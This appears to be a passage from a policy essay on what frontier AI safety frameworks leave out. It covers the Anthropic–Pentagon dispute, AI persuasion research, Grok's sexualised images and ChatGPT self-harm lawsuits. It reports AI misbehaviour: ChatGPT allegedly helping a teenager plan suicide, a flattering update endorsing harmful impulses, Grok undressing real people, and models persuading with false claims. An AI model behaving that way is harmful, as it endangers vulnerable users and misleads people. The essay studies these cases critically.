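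Developers already test for a small part of the ability to do people's jobs. Several frameworks have a threshold for automated AI research, so the companies that wrote them have to find out how much of their own researchers' work a model can do. The results would also help forecast job losses, but no framework requires safeguards based on such forecasts.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought openly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude for surveillance and military purposes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic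 to remove all its restrictions on use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers that might spy on or sabotage its systems.

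The two limits were in the terms of use. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the two uses had "never been included in our contracts". The court listed as undisputed facts that the usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit" and that Anthropic could not enforce it technologically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework had no threshold for surveillance and did not count autonomous weapons among the main dangers.

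Other accounts seem to contradict the court. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built the two limits into its models. An appeals court in Washington later found that, by its own admission, the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The accounts may partly describe different products. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Claude Gov had a monitoring system that could record risk scores but not intervene. Anthropic's training may still lead Claude Gov to refuse some tasks, but the evidence that a contract alone protected against these two uses is stronger than the evidence for a technical block.

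Amodei gave a different reason for each limit, and neither concern would have triggered a capability threshold. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. This requires reading, matching and summarising, and a threshold low enough to cover those abilities would cover every office assistant on the market. On fully autonomous weapons, he said today's models are not reliable enough. Capability thresholds miss that problem because developers set them for models that have become too capable.

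This episode gives critics a good deal of support. Anthropic considered two uses of its model unacceptable, but only a contract term prevented them, and a powerful customer could demand its removal. The company had no way to check whether the customer was complying. According to the California court, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so the protection covered only one supplier's model. The Pentagon's terms also allowed offensive cyber operations, although most frameworks treat help with cyberattacks as a danger. Anthropic clearly also cared who used the ability.

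The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues more bluntly that fear of uncontrollable AI distracts from the harm done by AI under human control. Its main example is Lavender. According to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used this system to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and often bombed them at home with their families. The army has denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If Abraham is right, the deaths followed from decisions about whom to strike and where, and a test for loss of control would have found nothing wrong.

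But in the dispute, Anthropic refused to give way on surveillance even though its framework left it out. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. A gap in a framework is therefore poor evidence for critics' inference that a company doesn't care about the harm. A surveillance threshold would probably not have protected Americans any better, since it would have determined when Anthropic could release a model, not what one customer could do with it afterwards. Anthropic's framework is also voluntary, and the Pentagon could have demanded changes to it just as easily.

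The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different statute, upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that it is for the President and the Secretary of War to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. If the ruling stands, a company that insists on limits like these risks losing business with the military and the Pentagon's contractors, and usage terms become a weak defence against the government.

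The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On this view, Congress decides what the military may do, and a supplier should not add its own rules. Amodei answered that the law had not caught up with the technology. Many of the critics would agree with him about surveillance but still be uneasy that a chief executive was setting the limits. Loi and colleagues want parliaments, workplaces and communities to settle such questions.

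### Whether a framework is the wrong instrument

A defender of the frameworks can accept nearly all of this and still conclude that, because these harms depend on employers, contractors and governments, a policy about the abilities of models is the wrong place to deal with them. Holding a model back would not have raised a Kenyan labeller's pay, and it would take a useful tool from everyone because some employers misuse it. Labour inspectors, employment tribunals and a law against buying personal data without a warrant would address the causes more directly. The European Union's AI Act already contains rules of this kind. According to Marsh, it sorts systems by use and requires those used in areas such as welfare or transport to meet particular standards.

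The critics' reply is strongest on data work, because the developer signs the contract with the labelling firm and no customer or regulator is closer to the harm. A company could promise labellers minimum pay and counselling in its framework now, without a capability threshold. Marsh wanted the audits then under discussion at the UK summit to cover the fair use of human labour and companies' data collection as well as safety tests.

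Responsibility for bias is more divided. Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers can often control how a model's flaws interact with its users, even when the interaction is complex. A developer chooses which products to sell to employers, what to tell them about the model's known biases and whether to investigate complaints. It can't see what a recruiter does with a score, but an employment regulator can find out. So the developer is responsible for some of the work even when there is a regulator.

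Dobbe would reject this division, because if only whole systems can be safe, a developer cannot certify the model and leave the rest to others. That argument is stronger than most critics need. It applies equally to biological weapons, where a developer would be reckless to skip the model test just because laboratories and DNA suppliers also affect the outcome. It is more convincing to argue that a model test can be necessary but not sufficient, and that a developer claims too much when it calls its model safe based on capability tests alone.

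Silva worries instead that the frameworks influence more than the companies' own decisions. Companies build the evaluations their frameworks call for, and those evaluations affect which research gets funded and published. If so, a framework can work reasonably well for its own narrow purpose and still do damage when governments and funders treat it as the definition of safety. That would be an argument against calling the frameworks complete safety policies, but not for adding a bias threshold, which would face the same measurement problems whatever the frameworks were called.

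## Whether other company policies cover the excluded harms

Silva's complaint would matter much less if companies dealt with discrimination, sexual images and propaganda somewhere else, and they say they do. Google describes its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) as a complement to its other "AI responsibility and safety practices, which address other risks". OpenAI makes the same point about smaller harms in its current framework. OpenAI (2023) had already called its first Preparedness Framework "just one piece of our overall approach to safety and alignment", alongside work on bias, false statements and misuse.

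A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with a model. A model specification describes how the company wants the model itself to behave. One goal of OpenAI's Model Spec is that models should not cause "serious harm to users or others" (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (thezvi) describes an earlier version, which told models not to produce hateful content about protected groups, encourage self-harm or help with the targeted manipulation of political views. A system card is a report on a new model's test results, which the company publishes at release. After release, staff and software look for abuse, and products have safeguards such as filters and parental controls.

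Companies have other rules about most of the harms that the critics list, with data work as the main exception. It is harder to judge whether those rules work, and the best evidence comes from harms that companies have had to handle outside their frameworks. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, while sexual images and self-harm were never in a framework.

### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework

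The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long one-to-one conversation, and that a model could supply it at almost no cost. It graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could match. A "medium" model was as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person, while a "high" one was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o rated the model medium in persuasion and low in the other three categories, so persuasion alone decided the overall rating.

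Eight months later OpenAI dropped the persuasion category entirely, without keeping it as a Research Category. It argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, and said it would instead rely on the Model Spec, a restriction on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse such as covert influence operations. It also supported an industry standard for recording where content came from, and bills on the subject in Florida and California. The old category had included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). In the 2025 version OpenAI mentions social engineering under long-range autonomy, a Research Category without its own threshold.

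*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an article in Fortune, quotes Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutions. She objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to particular people, such as children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. This is the argument from distribution again. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more worried about the timing, and said it would be troubling if companies stopped prioritizing a risk just as their models were getting closer to it.

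Safety researchers disagreed. One, who did not work at OpenAI and spoke anonymously, told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable place for rules on disinformation. He thought persuasion was hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical weapon, since people also use it for good ends. thezvi, who writes mostly about catastrophic risk, wanted OpenAI to restore the persuasion category. He argued that harm from persuasion might be impossible to undo, because the people persuaded would not want to undo it. Irremediable harm is one of OpenAI's own criteria. But his argument applies to a far more persuasive model than any that existed in 2025, whereas Radsch was talking about current users.

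### Google sets a threshold and OpenAI restores the name

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its capability threshold for harmful manipulation. Google has also tried to measure this ability, although the anonymous researcher thought that hard to do before release. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers told a model to manipulate people and then checked whether their beliefs or choices changed, such as how they invested in a simulation or which dietary supplements they preferred. They also counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, with and without instructions to do so. The model was least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a single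 persuasion score would give a company little information. King warns that laboratory results do not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, but Google used these tests on its model Gemini 3 Pro.

The threshold is still weak. King calls it exploratory and says that it concerns direct interactions between people and AI, which seems to leave out propaganda that a person writes with a model and posts elsewhere. In April 2026 Google added a lower kind of threshold to catch significant risks before they become severe, but only for weapons and for AI research and misalignment. Google may still release a model that reaches the manipulation threshold if it decides that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. In deciding, it can consider that competitors already sell similar models with few safeguards. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk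 thought the new version was an improvement but found that it still relied on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation in May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote that document to meet legal requirements, so the law is probably a bigger reason for the return than a change of mind. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous ability. For manipulation, it provides no such estimates or tiers, and it sets no threshold that a model could cross.

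### How persuasive the models are

A month later, a large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), made this harder to defend. It compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The team measured each persuader's effect against a control group that had chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

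On the human side, the elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half of them had already had about 10,000 or more such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
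| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They did slightly better, though the improvement could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

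Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead to the amount of information provided. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the more claims a persuader made, the more participants' opinions shifted. False claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

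In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

The effects faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, the team also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers dealing with strangers, and a campaign would struggle to get ordinary voters to type for 14 minutes.

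On OpenAI's 2023 scale, these models are clearly above medium, since they beat ordinary people by a wide margin and no individual human did better than the AI's average. Whether they are "high" is debatable, because matching a champion debater is not the same as matching a national leader, and an effect that mostly fades within a year may not be enough to change a country. The old framework would have required OpenAI to decide, and to hold back a "high" model until safeguards had reduced the risk, but the current framework doesn't require that decision.

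Some of the findings still favour OpenAI's approach. A company could limit the length and speed of political messages in its products without withholding a model, which is the sort of measure OpenAI has in mind when it says persuasion is better dealt with after release. Exposure also matters because the persuasive effect fades, and a developer sees exposure only once people are using the product. OpenAI's support for records of where content comes from looks less promising. Hackenburg and colleagues note that telling people a message came from an AI has not been found to make it less persuasive.

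The rules against manipulation have a gap too. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all argued for the positions the researchers gave them, mostly by supplying facts. King contrasts harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses, with rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence. A stream of plausible claims, some of them false, looks like rational persuasion to the reader. A ban on targeted manipulation of political views may not cover such claims either if the model makes the same case to everyone.

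Cost is the reason OpenAI gave for tracking persuasion in the first place, and it still applies. At the £12 an hour that the study paid its ordinary persuaders, 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost £280,000 in wages:

100,000 × 14 ÷ 60 × £12 = £280,000

A model can hold all of them at once for much less, and it would be better at it.

### Grok and the sexual images

The case of xAI's model Grok is a simpler test, because almost nobody disputes that the harm was serious. In late December 2025 X, the social network which has the same owner as xAI, made it easy for users to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Many asked it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days,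 about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The total includes images of people in swimwear, and the group did not look at users' requests, so the estimate does not show how many people had consented.

xAI had a usage policy that covered part of this. It prohibited the sexualisation of children and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". A picture of a real woman in a bikini she never wore may not be pornographic, so a good deal of the abuse arguably fell outside the wording. The policy was also addressed to users, although the company's own model was making the pictures and its own network was publishing them. Elon Musk, who runs both, at first took the same approach, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences. xAI's safety framework did not cover sexual images.

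On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, a move the British government called insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI on 14 January. That same day X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still produce such images in many cases.

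xAI could have found the problem beforehand. In August 2025 Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had given her topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift when she had not asked for nudity. With a threshold for sexual images of real people, and a duty to hold back a product that crossed it, xAI would have had to act on that report or openly break its own policy. Still, companies write their own frameworks, and one that left the fault in place for five months might never have adopted the threshold. The pressure that worked came from governments that could block the service or fine it.

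### ChatGPT and self-harm

OpenAI had more rules than xAI did, which makes its case more instructive. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, some over suicides and others over delusions that the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had encouraged.

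The Model Spec in force at the time prohibited models from encouraging self-harm. OpenAI also monitored conversations, and according to the complaint, its systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, yet nobody intervened and the conversations continued. If that is accurate, the company had a suitable rule and a working detector, but no obligation to act when the detector flagged a message. The family later added a claim that OpenAI had loosened the rule in 2024 by telling its models to stay in conversations about self-harm where they had previously refused. Some clinicians would defend staying in the conversation, because an abrupt refusal can leave a person in crisis alone.

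OpenAI denied responsibility in court. It argued that Adam had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But on the day of the lawsuit it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and cited "recent heartbreaking cases" as a reason for speaking about the subject then. It introduced parental controls a month later. By then, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had written to the company about the safety of young users, and the Federal Trade Commission had ordered it and six other firms to hand over information about chatbots and children. The order of events suggests that outside pressure achieved a good deal, but how much is uncertain because OpenAI may have been planning some of these changes anyway.

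In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 1.2 million people. Most of them presumably had these thoughts before they opened the app, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. But if its replies led to death or grave injury for only one in a thousand, that would be 1,200 people a week, and the total would pass OpenAI's threshold for severe harm within weeks. Nobody knows the true share, which could be far smaller. Still, the case for including self-harm in the framework is stronger than the case for including biased hiring, because death is irremediable and the possible numbers are not obviously too small.

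OpenAI also said that, by its own measure, a new version of its model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health. It already tested for self-harm, and it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the tests it runs before every release. OpenAI made these improvements without changing its safety framework, which gives some support to the view that other policies can cover the excluded harms, though it made them after the deaths.

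### Comparing the instruments

The table compares OpenAI's framework with its other policies. "None stated" means that OpenAI's published rules do not require the check, though the company may still carry it out.

| Instrument | Threshold set in advance | Duty to stop | Board review | Outside checks | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Yes, High and Critical | Yes, until safeguards are good enough | A board committee oversees decisions | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Yes, with some redactions |
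| Model Spec | No | No | None stated | None stated | Yes |
| Usage policy | No | Applies to customers, not to the model | None stated | None stated | Rules yes, enforcement in part |
| System card | No, it records results | No | None stated | Sometimes includes outside testers' results | Usually |
| Monitoring and product safeguards | OpenAI decides privately when to act | Can block a message or an account | None stated | None stated | Occasional reports |

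The other instruments are mostly published, and some act faster than a framework could, but they lack a point at which the company must stop. The Model Spec is the clearest example, because OpenAI releases models that fall short of it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimization and care, and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. That shortfall is reasonable for a statement of aims, but such a statement cannot replace a condition for release. System cards are not guaranteed either. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

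The framework's own duty to stop is weaker than it looks in the table. The Safety Advisory Group can only recommend, and OpenAI's leadership may reject its advice. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, though it must say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Outside testing depends on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that safety decisions "may be reviewed" by the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, which is weaker than "must be". Even so, someone at the company must record whether a model has crossed a threshold and what follows from it, which nobody has to do for self-harm or sexual images.

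OpenAI has shown that it could extend the duty. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, so that it endorsed users' doubts and harmful impulses, and withdrew it within days. The company admitted that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because its metrics looked good. It then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. This is close to what critics ask for, and OpenAI did it without a new framework or a threshold of several thousand deaths. But it made the promise in a blog post, which didn't define how much flattery would be too much or provide for an outsider to confirm that the company was keeping its promise.

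### Who tests for social impact

If harms such as bias belong in system cards, the cards should contain the evaluation results. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models against 183 evaluations that others carried out after release, and interviewed developers about their choices. The subjects included bias, unequal performance, privacy, environmental impact and the labour used to produce the data.

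The developers' reports contained little on most of these subjects, and reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics, nonprofits and other outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and more rigorously. Relying on outsiders is workable for bias, because anyone with access to a released model can test it, as Hofmann and his colleagues did with dialects. However, the results come after employers have started using the model.

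Outsiders cannot do the same for data work or energy use, because only the developer knows who labelled its data, how much it paid them and how much energy its training run used. Developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that such disclosures tended to get low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. The companies' answer to the critics is therefore weakest on labour. No threshold covers it, the usage policies govern what customers do, and the system cards seldom mention it.

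The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter that DAIR attacked, also grades companies on present-day harms. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts marks developers in six areas, including "current harms" and safety frameworks. In the July 2025 edition, OpenAI received a B for current harms and a C for its safety framework, Anthropic a B-minus and a C, and Google DeepMind a C-plus and a D-plus. xAI and Meta each received a D-plus in both areas, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each received a D for current harms and an F for their frameworks. No company did worse on current harms than on its framework, which is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were concentrating on catastrophe and neglecting everything else.

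The grades are less reassuring given what went into them. The panel relied largely on benchmark scores for harmful or untrustworthy output, how well models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and measures such as watermarking and the privacy of users' data. It had no indicator for hiring discrimination or data workers' pay. OpenAI received its B a month before the Raine family sued the company. The next edition, in December, urged OpenAI to do more to prevent suicide and psychosis among users and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. xAI's D-plus was a better guide, as it came five months before people began using Grok to digitally undress strangers.

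## The term "frontier AI" and the laws built on it

Governments can require what company policies leave optional, and in the Grok case their pressure brought changes within weeks. But the newest AI laws in the United States, and one part of the European Union's AI Act, apply only to the most capable models and cover much the same dangers as the companies' frameworks. AI ethics critics attribute this partly to the term "frontier AI", which they argue draws lawmakers' attention to what the next models might do and away from the ordinary software that already rejects job applicants and misjudges welfare claims.

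### How the word changed its meaning

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an academic who studies the governance of new technology, complained that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, looked for its origin and found older uses in news reports from about 2018 onward, several of them Chinese. *China Daily*, for instance, reported the science minister's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". In these reports "frontier" meant roughly "cutting-edge" and had no particular connection with danger.

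That connection dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks.) The paper gave four examples: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive personalised disinformation, causing catastrophic damage through cyberattacks, and evading human control. Eight of its 24 authors listed an AI developer or its research arm as an affiliation, and four of them listed OpenAI. Stilgoe was therefore wrong about the word but had a point about its new meaning.

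The group wanted a separate category because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is on sale, and a model that leaks or is open to download can spread and cannot be recalled. They wanted to regulate development only where the possible harm was so serious that later remedies would be insufficient. They did not have in mind harms such as hiring discrimination, which a court can, at least in principle, put right.

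The new meaning spread quickly. Later in July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. By September the UK government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Nerlich points out that its definition closely followed one that three of the paper's authors had published on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website.

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that people who promote the idea of existential risk popularised the term "frontier AI" to make that risk the main subject of AI policy. She considers the destruction of humanity by AI a fictitious scenario. In her view, the term rebrands large generative models that already cause psychological, social and environmental harm as a new technology whose dangers are still to come. She also finds a colonial mindset in the word "frontier".

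Her argument depends on the new meaning of the phrase, so the older uses don't affect it much. Anderljung and colleagues also support her in one respect, because they wrote that the foundation models then on sale posed risks but did not yet appear to have abilities dangerous enough to qualify as frontier AI. By that definition, ChatGPT was not frontier AI in 2023, and the harms that researchers had documented from it were a separate subject.

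Other people use the term for whatever models are most advanced at the time. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* takes its definition from the British government, which by 2024 was using the term for models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Some of Anderljung's co-authors also preferred this kind of definition, because a regulator can apply it without first determining whether a model is dangerous. So the products Helfrich worries about now count as frontier AI. But the laws that use the term usually pick out models by size and then regulate only the dangers in the 2023 definition.

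The colonial objection to the word "frontier" is reasonable as a complaint about advertising but weaker as an account of the laws. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, argue that talk of land grabs and gold rushes has long excused exploitation, and that technology companies use the metaphor to excuse a lack of oversight. In a statute, the word identifies the companies that have more duties than anyone else.

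Supporters of the term accepted that AI outside the category also needed regulation. Anderljung and colleagues called frontier rules "only one part of a broader policy portfolio" and wanted governments to deal urgently with the risks of current systems. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models but warns against limiting governance to them. It was posted on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom work on extreme risks. The critics' case therefore has to rest on how governments used the category.

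### The Bletchley summit

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) quotes its main passages in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute, Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

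They objected to the summit's agenda and its guest list. They wanted the summit to discuss people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists losing out to a few large companies. They also said that the government had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most, and that its invitations to civil society had been "selective and limited". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias, while businesses that profit from AI were setting the government's agenda.

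The complaint about the guest list is hard to answer, because Anderljung and colleagues had warned that rules relying on companies' expertise could end up favouring the companies. They had also recommended detailed input from academics and civil society before anyone put their proposals into practice. Four months later, the government gave the companies a central role and excluded most campaigners. The AI Fringe, a series of public events in London that week, included a wider range of people but had no part in the negotiations.

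The government had a better defence of the agenda. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, said in a podcast interview that no other international discussion had looked in depth at the frontier alone. Marsh replied that many well-funded organisations, often with links to technology companies, were already working on that, and that a government should be a counterweight to interests that already have money and attention. Both could be right, since many institutes worked on catastrophic risks but few intergovernmental meetings discussed them.

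The summit's results were less one-sided than the letter's signatories had feared. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that focused on frontier AI but also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights. In a speech in London on the first day, US vice-president Kamala Harris argued that a threat can be existential for one person, such as a patient who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The summit also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers more than catastrophic risks.

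Another criticism is that the summits achieved too little overall. *Frontier AI, Power and the Public Interest*, by Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, contrasts the rhetoric of a historic turning point with the results, which were mostly voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and safety institutes with limited powers. If so, people worried about catastrophe gained little at the expense of those worried about discrimination.

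### From safety to security

When the UK founded its AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, it planned to study dangerous abilities and the effects of AI on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

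This is close to what the critics had predicted, since a public body explicitly dropped discrimination from its remit and cited the seriousness of other risks. But the new remit still covered some present-day harms. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study the criminal use of AI, including for fraud and for producing child sexual abuse images.

The timing suggests a political motive too. Donald Trump had returned to office the month before, and his administration was hostile to work on bias in AI, which it associated with censorship. Three days before the renaming, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The phrase "bias or freedom of speech" fits that dispute better than it fits any argument about extinction. Catastrophic risk gave the institute a respectable focus, but probably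 did not by itself persuade ministers to drop bias from its work.

### What the thresholds leave out

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models need a way to identify them. Most have used the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in training, because it is objective and a developer can estimate it beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 operations as one possible line, without firmly recommending it. In October 2023, President Biden used the same figure as an interim threshold for reporting duties in an executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that no model on the market had reached the threshold at the time. The first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. California now also uses 10^26, and reserves its strictest rules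 for developers with revenue of at least $500 million. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though a developer can try to show otherwise.

Consider an invented vendor that sells software for ranking job applications. It has $20 million in annual revenue and trained its own model on past applications, using 10^21 operations. Compared with California's threshold:

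10^26 ÷ 10^21 = 100,000

$500 million ÷ $20 million = 25

The vendor would have to use 100,000 times as much computing power and earn 25 times as much money before the strictest rules applied to it. Lowering the threshold to include the vendor would make no sense, because the law would then also cover large numbers of harmless programs, and the duties it imposes would still be about weapons and cyberattacks.

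Suppose instead that the vendor rents a frontier model from a large developer, adds its own instructions, and sells the result to employers. The developer now has legal duties, but they concern catastrophe, and the framework it must publish need not mention hiring. Neither the vendor nor the employer who rejects the applicants is a frontier developer, so these duties do not apply to them.

Anderljung and colleagues intended much of this. Their definition excludes narrow-purpose models, even dangerous ones, on the grounds that more targeted regulation may suit them better. Lawmakers have sometimes covered narrow models anyway. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. Nobody has set a lower threshold for hiring models, and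 there is no good reason to, because the danger of a program that ranks applicants comes from how employers use it.

Other critics object to the thresholds for different reasons. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that computing power is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on computing power can easily fail to serve its purpose. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) concludes that compute thresholds do not properly separate risky models from others. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the number of notable models exceeding 10^26 operations will reach about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, far more than the handful of systems the rule was meant for.

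*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls the problem "governance misspecification", meaning that a legal term stops matching what lawmakers cared about. Its example is American export control in the 1990s, when officials had to revise their definition of a high-performance computer six times within a decade. All these complaints are about finding the right models for rules on extreme danger, so even a perfect threshold would do no more for the rejected job applicant than the present one does.

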